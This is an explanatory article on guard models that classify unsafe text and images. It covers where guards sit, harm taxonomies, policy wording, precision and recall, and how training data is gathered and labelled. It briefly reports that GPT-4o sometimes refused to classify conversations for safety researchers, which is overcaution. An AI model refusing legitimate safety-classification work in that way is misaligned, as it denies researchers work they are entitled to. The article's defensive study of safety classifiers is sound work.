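# Guard models for unsafe text and images: building them, adapting them to regions, and testing them

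## What a guard model does and where it sits

A guard model is a classifier used only to judge whether content breaks a safety policy, a set of written rules about what a product allows. The content can be a user's prompt, an image, an AI system's reply, or a combination of these. The output is usually "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category of harm. Companies place guards around chat assistants, image generators and online platforms. Developers generally build guards for text and images by further training a vision-language model (VLM) on labelled examples. A VLM is a general-purpose model that takes images and text together and produces text.

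NVIDIA's announcement of one such guard, *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B* (2026), gives a simple example. A photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless with the text "this is a great tool for cooking", but with "I'm going to use this to harm someone" the same photograph becomes part of a threat that a moderator should deal with at once. A classifier that takes only the image has to return the same verdict for both posts, so one of its verdicts will be wrong.

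A text-only classifier would probably cope with the knife, since the second caption is alarming whatever "this" refers to. But it can't judge "how do I buy this", a prompt discussed in *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024). The question is innocent under a photograph of running shoes but becomes a request for help with a crime under a photograph of a bag of heroin. Harm that appears only when an image and a text, each harmless alone, are combined is usually called cross-modal risk. *SingGuard* (Ant Group, 2026) creates such cases for training by splitting one harmful intention across a picture and a sentence so that neither looks harmful alone.

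### Taxonomy and policy

"Unsafe" means very little without written rules. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's first guard, separates two things a developer needs before building a guard: a taxonomy, which lists the harm categories it should recognise, and guidelines, which set where the line falls within each category. For example, "Guns and illegal weapons" is a category in a taxonomy, and the guidelines determine whether a museum's photograph of a musket falls under it.

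A policy is the full set of rules for a given product or place, including exceptions, so two companies can share a taxonomy and still disagree about many borderline images. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cannabis, which some countries permit and others do not, so the correct verdict on images in the same category can differ by country.

A developer can give a guard its policy in two ways. The older way is to train a classifier on thousands of examples that people have labelled according to the policy. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts it, and has to infer the rules from what the flagged examples have in common. This produces a fixed-policy guard, which applies the same definition of "unsafe" for every user and must be retrained when the policy changes. A policy-adaptive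 guard instead receives the policy as text with each request. This is convenient, but whether the guard follows the text needs testing. It also gives whoever writes the rules more responsibility, because such a guard, for example *SingGuard*, may label a real danger safe if the policy does not cover it.

### Where the checks happen

A guard in a chat product can sit in front of the assistant, where it checks the user's prompt, or behind it, where it checks the reply. Inan and colleagues treat these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly provide them. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, and the assistant advises stealing one from the zoo. The guard should pass the prompt and flag the reply under criminal planning.

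Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the description published with a later guard, sets out the trade-offs between checking the prompt and checking the reply. A check on the prompt can catch a problem before the assistant has produced anything. A check on the reply lets the assistant try to handle a bad prompt well, so the user loses an answer only if the answer itself is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering replies did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more. An operator can do both for additional security.

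Images are another reason to check the assistant's reply. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the guard may be unable to tell which object the user means. Chi and colleagues recommend judging the reply in such cases. That seems right, because a reply with directions to a shoe shop, for example, would resolve the ambiguity.

Most assistants display their replies while still generating them, so a check that runs at the end comes after the user has read the text. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores the risk at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the reply appears, so that the product can stop the reply partway through a sentence.

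A guard can act in more places when a system handles images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists three: screening the pictures people upload, holding back generated pictures that break the rules, and deciding whether other models should process a sensitive picture at all. A single product can use several checks. OpenAI says ChatGPT Images 2.5 refuses some requests before they reach the image generator. A monitoring model then examines all the text and images going into the generator and can block the job. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

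Guard models can also check content that no AI system produced. For its video product Sora 2, OpenAI runs safety models on users' comments as well as on prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. The rules can cover less serious problems too. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might want to flag posts that discuss cheating, or that a review site might want to flag reviews that look fake.

### After a flag

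The product's operator decides what action follows from the guard's verdict. Blocking is the bluntest option, but the product might instead show a warning, blur the picture until the user clicks, offer a helpline number, or queue the item for human review. Helff and colleagues define their "unsafe" rating as meaning that an image requires further examination, which is a much weaker claim than that it should be deleted. With *PGuard*, the operator can choose for each category of harm whether to record the flag, interrupt the reply or steer it elsewhere.

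A flag can also trigger a review by a slower guard. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers designed to miss very little, then has a reasoning model review whatever they flag. Sometimes the reasoning model runs in the background while the user continues, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the model judges the content unsafe. Background review suits mild harms better than severe ones, because someone may see the content before OpenAI intervenes.

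### Hash matching, nudity detectors and refusals

Several older, simpler tools appear to do the same job as a guard model. A keyword filter, for example, searches text for listed words. A list containing "knife" would match neither of the two knife captions, because neither uses the word. A list containing "harm" would match the threatening caption, but it would also match an advertisement for a spatula that will not harm a non-stick pan.

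Hash matching is the equivalent for pictures, and it works much better. A program computes a fingerprint, called a hash, from a file and compares it with a database of fingerprints from known illegal or harmful files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which find exact copies, from perceptual hashes, which find images that look very similar. *Separating fact from fiction*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse imagery online, summarises the method as one question, "is this number in the database". PhotoDNA, a well-known perceptual hashing system, can recognise a known image even after someone has altered it to evade detection.

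Hash matching does not judge what a picture shows. Ofcom notes that a perceptual hash can match two similar-looking images of different things, and a new photograph of abuse has no entry to match. A guard can assess a picture that nobody has catalogued, but its judgements may be wrong. Hash matching remains in use for known material and is spreading. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommends that certain services adopt it. People are still involved in hash matching, and Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* covers how much of the content they should check.

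Single-category image detectors are closer to guard models. They are trained classifiers, so they generalise to new pictures, but each detects only one category, such as nudity in the case of NudeNet. Helff and colleagues criticise such tools as rigid and insensitive to context. Even a perfect nudity detector would flag both a pornographic image and a nude picture in a medical textbook, so it could not by itself enforce a policy that permits the textbook. This limitation matters less for categories with hardly any legitimate exceptions, such as child sexual abuse images, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a dedicated classifier alongside the company's general-purpose systems.

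Confusing a guard model's block with an assistant's own refusal causes the most trouble. Developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, so a user who sees "I can't help with that" cannot tell whether the assistant declined or a guard blocked the exchange. Chi and colleagues call the trained behaviour model-level mitigation and classifiers around the assistant system-level mitigation. If a system uses both, an attacker has to get past both. The operator can also replace a guard without changing the assistant, and can use it to check posts the assistant never handles.

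The same researchers ran into this difference when they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, to classify conversations as a comparison for their guard. A guard has to examine harmful material to do its job, but GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify a conversation on safety grounds. The researchers had to count those refusals as verdicts of "unsafe".

The boundary has since blurred a little. *PGuard* is a small classifier attached to the assistant's internal activations, the numbers the assistant computes as it produces each word. It is still a guard model because the assistant's weights stay frozen, its way of generating replies does not change, and the classifier's output is a score for the operator.

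### A short history

Before 2023, a developer who wanted a filter for a chatbot would probably have borrowed one built for online comments, such as Google's Perspective API. Inan and colleagues listed the problems with using these tools for chatbots: they did not distinguish a user's messages from an assistant's, each enforced one fixed policy, outsiders could use them only through a paid or limited service and could not retrain them, and the underlying models were small. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights), fine-tuned to label text. Meta used a modest data set of 13,997 labelled prompts and replies and held back a quarter of them for evaluation. Every request to the model included the list of categories, and some training examples had categories removed so that the model would learn to ignore any that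 were not listed. Llama Guard was therefore already intended to adapt to the policy it was given.

Guard models for images followed in 2024. LlavaGuard, from a group centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt, judges a picture against a policy and returns a rating, a category and a written rationale. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta described in a paper that November, instead judges conversations about a picture, with one picture per prompt. Helff and colleagues, who developed LlavaGuard, argue that a guard built for conversations is not good enough for moderating images on their own.

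*ShieldGemma 2* (April 2025) describes an image guard from Google. The guard accepts a policy that the user writes, but Google tuned it on only three: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, and violence and gore. It isn't designed for conversations that mix text and images, or for harm that arises from words laid over a picture, so the knife example is outside its scope. Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, accepts several images at once as well as text.

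Policies written by the operator became the main selling point in October 2025 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a text model (*User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*). Models that apply such policies to images soon followed. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) introduced SafeGuard-VL in March, and SingGuard and PolicyShiftGuard arrived in June and July. In August, Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presented a guard whose policy is a plain yes-or-no question, such as whether an image is safe to show to a minor. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judges the prompt, image and reply together under a supplied policy.

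*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the basic design to video and audio. The guards in *SafeAtlas-VL*, also from 2026, predict a continuous score instead of a safe or unsafe label. They learn this score from labels on a five-level scale.

### Counting the mistakes

A guard can fail by passing something unsafe or by flagging something safe, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate the two errors. In a hypothetical example, an operator runs a guard on 100 items that people have already labelled, 20 of them as unsafe.

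| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe item | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe item | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe (16 of 24, or about 67%). The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard wrongly flags (8 of 80, or 10%). People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. Here, the eight wrongly flagged items are a third of all flagged items but a tenth of all safe items. The same guard would have lower precision in real traffic, where unsafe items are usually much rarer than one in five.

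F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard can't score well by doing well on only one of them. A guard that flagged all 100 items would have perfect recall and a precision of 20%. Its F1 would be 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.60, which looks respectable even though the guard is useless.

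Plain accuracy is more likely to mislead. The guard in the table is right on 88 of 100 items, but a program that passed every item would be right on 80.

F1 ignores the 72 safe items that the guard correctly passed. It also depends on which class is counted as positive. Singh and colleagues compute it over the unsafe class, which is the sensible choice for a guard. Computed over the safe class, the same table gives 0.92. F1 over the unsafe class is not useful when a test set has no unsafe items, so for harmless images they report the false-positive rate. The *ShieldGemma 2* team did much the same after relabelling a public test set under their own policies left few unsafe images in two of their three categories. Chi and colleagues report precision, recall, F1 and the false-positive rate together, so readers can see what kind of mistakes a guard makes as well as how many.

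## Choosing the categories of harm

Anyone building a guard model has to decide which harms it should recognise, and there is no agreed list. Singh and colleagues count this among the main difficulties of preparing data for Nemotron 3.5, because every data set and every guard uses its own categories of harm. Most developers borrow a taxonomy and adjust it.

The closest thing to a public standard is a taxonomy from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics that runs AI benchmarks. Its working group wrote the taxonomy because it found gaps in the existing ones, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares the new taxonomy with 17 others. The later version, in *AILuminate* (2025), defines 12 hazards for testing the text replies of general-purpose chatbots. Meta based Llama Guard 4's categories on the MLCommons taxonomy.

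NVIDIA drew some of its categories from hazards that annotators described in their own words. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) started with 12 core categories that overlapped with established taxonomies. Annotators who could not place an item chose "Other" and could describe the hazard. The team later sorted those descriptions into nine more categories, including malware, manipulation and unauthorised advice. Singh and colleagues added economic harm for Nemotron 3.5. Its default list has 24 entries: 22 kinds of harm, "Other", and "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous items.

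Other published counts need the same care. *SingGuard* lists 8 dimensions, 27 categories and more than 80 risk types, but one dimension and one category are for benign content. Shieldstral, the Mistral guard that answers yes-or-no questions, has a training taxonomy with 11 super-classes and, at the narrowest level, 73 leaf categories. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), its developers derived these categories from 11 taxonomies already used in public data sets.

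### Five taxonomies side by side

The table shows where each guard's default taxonomy puts the main harms. For Shieldstral it gives super-classes unless it says otherwise.

| Harm | Nemotron 3.5 | SingGuard | LlavaGuard | Llama Guard 4 (MLCommons) | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Violence; threat | Violent crime | Violence, harm or cruelty | Violent crimes | Violence and physical harm |
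| Hate | Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | Hate, humiliation, harassment | Hate | Hate, discrimination and harassment |
| Adult sexual content | Sexual | Adult sexual content | Sexual content; nudity | Sexual content | Sexual content and exploitation |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | A leaf category |
| Weapons | Guns and illegal weapons | Weapons; weapons of mass destruction | Weapons or substance abuse | Indiscriminate weapons | Two leaf categories |
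| Privacy | Personal information | Privacy leakage | None | Privacy | Privacy and data protection |
| Politics | One label, shared with misinformation | Five categories | None | Elections | Political and social order |
| Misinformation | Shared with politics | Harmful disinformation | None | None | No super-class |
| Copyright | Copyright, trademark, plagiarism | Copyrighted content | None | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
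| Unauthorised advice | Unauthorised advice | None | None | Specialised advice | No super-class |
| Animal abuse | None | Three categories | Animal cruelty | Within violent crimes | Environmental and animal welfare |

All five cover violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, weapons, drugs and other crime, but categories with similar names sometimes differ in scope. The MLCommons hazard for weapons, for example, covers nuclear, chemical, biological and similar weapons, while the illegal manufacture of a gun falls under non-violent crimes.

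Some categories appear in only some guards, depending heavily on where a guard comes from and what it is for. SingGuard, from the Chinese company Ant Group, has by far the most detailed political section, covering advocacy of fundamental change to a political system, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, and insults to public officials. Many democracies protect at least some of that speech, so an operator there would want to remove these categories before using the default list. LlavaGuard has no political category.

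Unauthorised advice is a category for chatbots. *AILuminate*, which calls it specialised advice, treats a reply that gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer as unacceptable, even if the advice is right. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but annotators do not check the advice itself, so bad advice passes if it has a disclaimer. Specialised advice and sexual content are the standard's two "contextual" hazards, which an operator may switch off if they do not matter for the product.

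Copyright and defamation are hard for any guard to judge because the verdict often depends on facts that are not in the item. A still from a film looks the same whether or not the person posting it has a licence. *AILuminate* defines defamation as a verifiably false claim that is likely to injure a living person's reputation, and a small classifier cannot verify claims. A developer can include these categories, but a flag is then closer to a request for human review than to a finding.

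### Harms in pictures and harms in words

Text taxonomies leave out some things that matter in pictures. Helff and colleagues gave LlavaGuard separate categories for nudity and sexual content, which they consider more relevant to images, and added one for disasters and emergencies. The disaster category prohibits pictures of people killed or hurt in such events but allows respectful news coverage. SingGuard has a category for horror and disturbing content, including extreme gore.

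Other categories arise mainly in text. Llama Guard 4's category for the abuse of code-running tools applies only to text, and a photograph without words probably could not defame someone or give unauthorised legal advice. But images can contain words, so a guard that checks images only for gore and nudity will pass a screenshot of a phishing email.

A developer who applies a text taxonomy to images has to rewrite the definitions, even if the category names stay the same, because verbs that suit text may not suit pictures. *AILuminate* mostly counts a reply as harmful if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" a crime, and allows replies that describe one. That suits a chatbot, but a photograph of a street fight does not obviously enable or endorse anything. LlavaGuard's rule on violence instead excludes content that shows people planning or engaging in it, with exceptions for education and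 historical events.

A guard that accepts images may check them for only some of its categories. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a classifier for text and images. According to *OpenAI Moderation API*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, the classifier checks images only for violence, self-harm and sexual content. If so, a low hate score for an uploaded meme is not evidence that the picture is free of hate.

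### Writing a category that a model can apply

Default definitions vary widely in length. Nemotron 3.5's standard prompt lists only category names, such as "Sexual", so each category's boundary is whatever the model learned in training. SingGuard's standard prompt has a line for each dimension. *AILuminate* describes acceptable and unacceptable replies for each hazard, and LlavaGuard lists what an image "should not" and "can" contain. The policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* also give examples of safe and unsafe images under each rule.

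A complete nudity rule for a photo-sharing site might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Photographs and photorealistic generated images of adults. Paintings, drawings and sculpture are outside this category. |
| Not allowed | Visible genitals, anus or female nipples. |
| Allowed | The same body parts in medical, breastfeeding, educational or news images, if the picture or its caption makes the purpose clear. |
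| Conflicts | An exception overrides the ban unless the pose or caption is sexual. |
| Missing context | If the purpose is unclear, send the image to a human reviewer. |
| Neighbouring rule | If anyone shown may be under 18, use the child-safety category, which has none of these exceptions. |

The scope line determines whether art is allowed, so the model doesn't have to decide what counts as art. LlavaGuard allows artistic nudity only if no genitals are visible, so a photograph of Michelangelo's *David* would break its rule as written. But one of the policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* lists *David* by name as safe.

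Each harm needs its own exceptions. For hate, *AILuminate* permits educational and documentary uses and calls for victims to be portrayed respectfully. It also permits characters in a story to say things the assistant could not say in its own voice, so a robber may urge an accomplice to go through with a heist. One of the graphic-violence rules in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* permits factual news footage, surgical videos and scenes from horror films, but not a fatal accident shown purely to shock.

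A vague verb can make a carefully defined category too broad. LlavaGuard's policy forbids content that promotes tobacco, alcohol or cannabis. In a published example from its data set, a photograph of someone holding a bottle of alcohol is labelled "unsafe", and the written rationale treats drinking as promotion. On that reading, almost any picture of a party would break the rule. If the rule was aimed at advertising, "advertises or encourages" would have been better wording, ideally with an ordinary party photograph among the safe examples.

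The rule also needs an instruction for doubtful cases. *AILuminate* tells annotators to lean towards "benign" when content is truly ambiguous and to request another review when they cannot decide. The "Needs Caution" label in Aegis 2.0 leaves the decision to each operator, who can block those items or let them through.

### A clinical photograph under two rules

Suppose a surgeon posts a photograph of a patient's chest after the removal of one breast, with the other nipple visible. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* contains five policies of increasing strictness, which Google's Gemini model generated for testing guards. One of these policies allows the photograph and another prohibits it.

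The middle policy, described as an industry standard, prohibits images of "genitalia, the anus, or female nipples", but a bracketed exception after "nipples" allows post-mastectomy, breastfeeding, medical and educational contexts, so the photograph is safe. The strictest policy, written for an imaginary religious state, counts any depiction of nudity as unsafe except "medical or anatomical drawings" that authorised institutions use for clinical and educational purposes. The photograph is therefore unsafe under this policy, though a diagram of the same operation could be allowed.

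The middle policy is unclear about a dermatologist's photograph of a genital rash, because the bracketed exception could apply to everything in the list or only to nipples. The policy's safe examples include medical diagrams but no clinical photographs of genitals, and its unsafe examples include any image in which genitals are clearly visible. Two careful people could disagree about whether the photograph is allowed, although the policy's author probably wanted medical pictures to pass.

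LlavaGuard's nudity rule has a similar gap. It prohibits visible genitals and exposed breasts but allows educational content about the human body, with no order of priority between the two. A guard will still return a verdict on a medical photograph that shows genitals, and the operator may never notice that the rule did not determine the verdict. Adding "medical photographs are allowed even if genitals are visible" would close the gap in both policies.

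Another problem with the strictest policy's exception is that a guard that receives only the image cannot determine whether an authorised institution is using it. Writers of medical exceptions should name evidence detectable in the image, such as a surgical drape, a measuring scale or a clinical caption, or have the product supply the missing fact with each request. Such visible evidence is easy to fake, so a site with many dishonest users might accept only the information supplied by the product.

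### Mapping one taxonomy onto another

Developers often need to translate between taxonomies, either to combine data sets for training or to compare guards on the same test. The translation is sometimes simple. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a guard with seven categories, made by grouping the 12 *AILuminate* hazards so that each category has enough training examples. Two of the categories also go somewhat beyond *AILuminate*. To compare the guard with the benchmark, its developers expand each category back into its hazards, which they call "a lossy but consistent transformation". It is lossy because the label for a category that combines three hazards doesn't show which of them was present.

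This loss is at least predictable. A worse problem arises when two taxonomies divide the same material along different lines. Shieldstral's developers wrote a separate taxonomy for testing, with 12 super-classes and 52 leaf categories, and deliberately made it different from the training taxonomy. Ten of the 12 super-classes have a rough counterpart in the training taxonomy, but none of the leaves match one to one. The training taxonomy divides sexual material largely by how explicit it is, while the test taxonomy divides it by consent. An item labelled "sexual explicit" might belong under pornography or sexual assault, and someone has to look at the item again to decide because the label doesn't record consent.

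Categories with similar names can also cover different things. *AILuminate* includes cluster munitions among indiscriminate weapons. SingGuard's category for weapons of mass destruction lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a cluster bomb would presumably go under ordinary weapons. *AILuminate* covers unlawful violence towards animals, whereas SingGuard also covers neglecting or humiliating them, even when this is legal.

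Data sets can still disagree when their labels are reduced to "safe" and "unsafe". Profanity is a category in Nemotron 3.5's list but not an MLCommons hazard, so a harmless sentence with a swear word in it can be unsafe in one data set and safe in another. The photograph of the drinker would be unsafe under LlavaGuard's rule but would probably break none of the MLCommons rules. A model trained on both sets of labels without being told which rules applied would learn from contradictory examples. A guard that correctly applies its own policy can also lose points on a test that uses a different one.

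There are two main ways to reduce the damage. *SingGuard* describes mapping labels from public data sets onto its own taxonomy, asking a model to check each result against the new definitions, and relabeling the examples that fail. Shieldstral's developers kept more of the original meaning by turning each label into a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and adding instructions suited to the label's data set. This avoids forcing every source into one list of categories, but it can't recover distinctions the original annotators didn't record.

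A smaller problem is that guards number their categories differently. S6 is suicide and self-harm in Nemotron 3.5's list but specialised advice in Llama Guard 4's. An operator who stores only the codes and later changes guards could send people in crisis a warning about financial advice.

### A few broad categories or many narrow ones

Narrow categories give an operator finer control. LlavaGuard puts weapons and drugs in one category, so a legal cannabis shop that switched it off would also lose its checks for illegal weapons. The shop could edit individual lines of the rule instead, but two categories would be simpler. Narrow categories also let the operator tell a user why a post was blocked, which is one reason Ghosh and colleagues give for predicting categories at all.

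Adding categories may also improve the basic safe-or-unsafe verdict. Ghosh and colleagues found that their guard made this decision better when its prompt added the nine additional categories to the core ones. They attribute the gain to a test set with many cases of phishing, malware and unauthorised advice, which the core list did not name. This result supports covering more kinds of harm, but it doesn't show that splitting an existing category into smaller ones would help.

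*Shieldstral* provides more direct evidence about fine distinctions between categories. It used a language model to rewrite safe texts into unsafe ones, then paired each new text with two questions. One asked about the category the text violated, where the correct answer was "yes", and the other asked about a neighbouring category, where it was "no". Adding these examples to the training data raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a validation set built from the 52-leaf test taxonomy. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, but precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so a larger share of the texts it flagged were false alarms. On validation data from Aegis 2.0, which has broader categories, F1 fell slightly, from 88.5% to 87.1%.

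Broad categories can reduce disagreement among annotators. If annotators must pick one of several overlapping labels, some of their disagreements will be about which label fits rather than whether the content is harmful. Nemotron 3.5's list, for example, includes criminal planning, illegal activity, fraud and economic harm, and a request for help with an investment scam could reasonably go under any of them. The MLCommons group tried to make its early categories mutually exclusive, but *AILuminate* accepts that a reply may violate several and asks annotators only whether it violates any. Broad categories also help with training, because rare categories give a model few examples to learn from.

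Long lists are harder for the guard as well. Ant Group's developers found that checking content against each category's rules separately was more reliable than putting all the rules in one prompt, because unrelated rules interfered with the decision. Separate checks take longer, since 30 rules require 30 runs. To save time, the developers process the content once and then evaluate all the rules in parallel, with each rule hidden from the others. With 30 rules, the smallest SingGuard model ran more than five times as fast this way as it did with separate runs.

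A hierarchy is the sensible compromise for most developers. Annotators can record a narrow label while the operator sets actions and reports accuracy for the broad category above it. Developers can merge narrow labels later with a line of code, but to split a broad one they have to pay people to look at every item again. I would not give a narrow category its own automatic action until it has enough examples to measure how well the guard detects it.

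### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse needs its own category, separate from adult sexual content, because operators switch the adult category off. *AILuminate* makes sexual content optional but includes child sexual exploitation in the minimum that applies everywhere. It also prohibits replies that describe the sexual abuse of a child, although it allows descriptions of murder. LlavaGuard's nine categories include no equivalent, so if an adult site exempted sexual content and nudity, the remaining policy would have no clear rule against images of child sexual abuse.

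A category in a general guard is still not enough for sexual abuse images of children. Developers normally collect examples, show them to annotators and often publish the result. An ordinary developer cannot do any of this with these images, because possessing or sharing them is a crime in most countries. Helff and colleagues filled gaps in their data with pictures from web searches, which developers cannot do for this category. Some countries, including Britain, ban artificial examples as well.

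Platforms therefore use hash matching to find known images of child sexual abuse and specialist classifiers to find new ones. These classifiers are built by organisations with legal arrangements for handling the material. OpenAI allows only approved organisations to use its image classifier. A general guard can still flag written requests for this material, as Nemotron 3.5 does under "Sexual (minor)", and can send suspicious images to the restricted system. The developer should not present the guard's score as a test for abuse images, because a developer without lawful access to examples cannot measure how many the guard misses.

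## Gathering and labelling examples

Developers can find or write almost any amount of unsafe text, but unsafe images are scarce in most categories of harm, and those that exist are difficult to store, share and show to annotators. Child sexual abuse images are the extreme case. Developers have found several ways around the shortage of unsafe images, and each affects what the guard model learns.

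### Why pictures are scarce

For Shieldstral, Mistral's developers drew 45.2 million text samples from public data sets but could assemble only 4.5 million samples with images. According to *Shieldstral*, public image sets are fewer and smaller than text sets and cover fewer kinds of harm, and language models can generate unsafe text but not unsafe images. Image generators can fill some of the gaps, but Singh and colleagues, who built Nemotron 3.5, criticise two well-known public sets for relying on synthetic images that are often blurry and lack the cultural detail of real content.

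Legal limits make the shortage worse. A picture may show a real person, belong to a photographer or depict something regulated, and any of these can stop a developer from sharing it. NVIDIA could not release some of its data for licensing and privacy reasons. Mistral's developers tested Shieldstral on only part of LlavaGuard's public test set because some of the images were unavailable.

Legal caution also affects which pictures a data set includes. *SafeAtlas-VL* started with about 238 million candidate pictures and excluded any that seemed to show minors, identifiable faces, watermarks, or clear privacy or ownership problems. After several more filters, 746,895 different images remained for training. Leaving out identifiable faces protects the people in the pictures, but a guard trained only on this data has probably had few examples of the selfies and party photographs common on social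 networks.

Labelling harmful images also puts a strain on annotators. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe the precautions for DIVE, Google's collection of safety ratings for AI-generated images. The rating form first showed only the text prompt, and raters then chose whether to see the picture or skip it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed the 5,372 comments these raters left and counted 233 mentions of fear, more than of any other emotion. Google recruited only people who had agreed in advance to see harmful content. That was clearly right, but it meant that the people most upset by such pictures had no say in the labels.

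### Starting from the picture

For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA's own annotators both built and labelled the examples. NVIDIA tried three methods. In the first, a program wrote a prompt and a caption describing a suitable picture, and the annotator searched a list of approved sources for a match. In the second, the annotator received real pictures, discarded those that did not fit the target category, and wrote a prompt for each of the rest. In the third, the annotator received only the list of approved sources, then found the picture, chose the category and wrote the prompt.

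The first arrangement was 25–30% slower than the second, even though the annotator only had to find a picture. Annotators struggled to find pictures that matched the captions and often had to use a different one. A program can describe any scene, but an approved library contains only scenes that have been photographed and licensed. A developer with a limited budget should therefore start from the pictures. The third arrangement is the most demanding for annotators, and NVIDIA used it for categories where it had no good ready-made prompts.

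In all three arrangements, NVIDIA sent the finished prompt and picture to a group of three VLMs to generate a candidate reply. The same annotator then labelled the prompt, the picture and the reply. Doubtful labels found in a quality check went back to that annotator for correction, and a final audit covered a random 10% of the annotations.

Of the training images that came through this process, 99% are real photographs or text on a plain background. We can't tell from this combined figure how many are photographs. NVIDIA's real pictures came from a small number of approved sources, which Singh and colleagues warn may over-represent some places, groups of people and styles of image.

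NVIDIA added existing text data, harmless documents and charts, and synthetic examples of content that is rare, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to produce to the training mixture. It also translated the human-labelled examples from English to cover 12 languages. Each translation keeps the original label, so one person's judgement of an English example also has to hold for the Hindi and Thai versions.

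### What one annotator cannot reveal

If 60% of competent annotators would call a picture unsafe, a data set with one annotator per item will record it as either "unsafe" or "safe", depending on who saw it. Either label will look as certain as the label on a photograph of a beheading. The developer cannot tell a careless mistake from a case on which careful people disagree. NVIDIA's quality check can catch a label that breaks the instructions, but it cannot measure how often a second annotator would have chosen differently.

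*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), a competition to detect hate in memes, gives an idea of how much single labels can differ from carefully settled ones. Three annotators reviewed each meme, and experts settled the cases with significant disagreement. The paper reports an agreement score of 68.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect. A different set of annotators labelled the final test set and matched the correct labels 84.7% of the time. On similar material, a data set with one label per item might therefore differ from a carefully settled one on about 15% of items.

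NVIDIA's 10% audit could supply the missing measurement with little extra work. If the auditors labelled their sample before seeing the first annotator's verdict, the company could publish an agreement rate for each category. Low agreement in a category would suggest that its definition needs rewriting.

### Turning many data sets into one question

Mistral's developers mostly used labels made by others, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. Each sample has a context-setting instruction, a question, and the content to judge, and the correct output is the single word "yes" or "no".

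The sources differed in how bad something had to be before it counted as unsafe, so the instruction tells the model how strict to be. The developers wrote a separate conversion program for each source, based on the source's own description, and assigned the source a strict, moderate or lenient standard. Data sets of jailbreaks (attempts to trick an assistant into breaking its rules) and of unsafe pictures got strict instructions, which tell the model to flag borderline cases. General safety, hate speech and toxicity sets got moderate instructions. Sets about the quality of replies got lenient instructions, which count only clearly harmful content. Because the instructions differ, a rude joke can be a "yes" in one source and a "no" in another without teaching the model a contradiction.

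This works only as well as the developers understand each source. A data set's labels can be strict about sex and lenient about insults, and a single setting for the whole set would hide that difference.

The final dataset had 54.1 million samples, made up of the 45.2 million public text samples, 4.4 million that a language model had rewritten to contrast neighbouring categories, and the 4.5 million with images. Each sample pairs content with a question, and the same content can appear in several samples, so there are fewer distinct texts and images than samples. A violent post might appear with "Is this message unsafe?" and "Does this content promote violence?", both answered "yes", and again with a question about a category it does not violate, answered "no". Because far more of the possible questions about any post have the answer "no", the developers also duplicated the "yes" samples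 with new wording to balance the two answers.

For pictures, the developers added ordinary object-recognition data sets and treated those images as safe. This is an easy way to show a guard what normal pictures look like, and a guard that has seen only moderation data may well flag too many harmless images. But nobody had checked the ordinary pictures against a safety policy. A street scene with a beer advertisement is safe under most policies but unsafe under a strict rule on alcohol. Ordinary pictures are also too easy to tell from harmful ones, so the developers paired pictures with near-miss questions from neighbouring categories as well. To vary the questions, they had a language model write about 2,000 wordings across 14 kinds of visual harm. About 30% were reversed, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so the guard could not simply learn that "yes" means danger.

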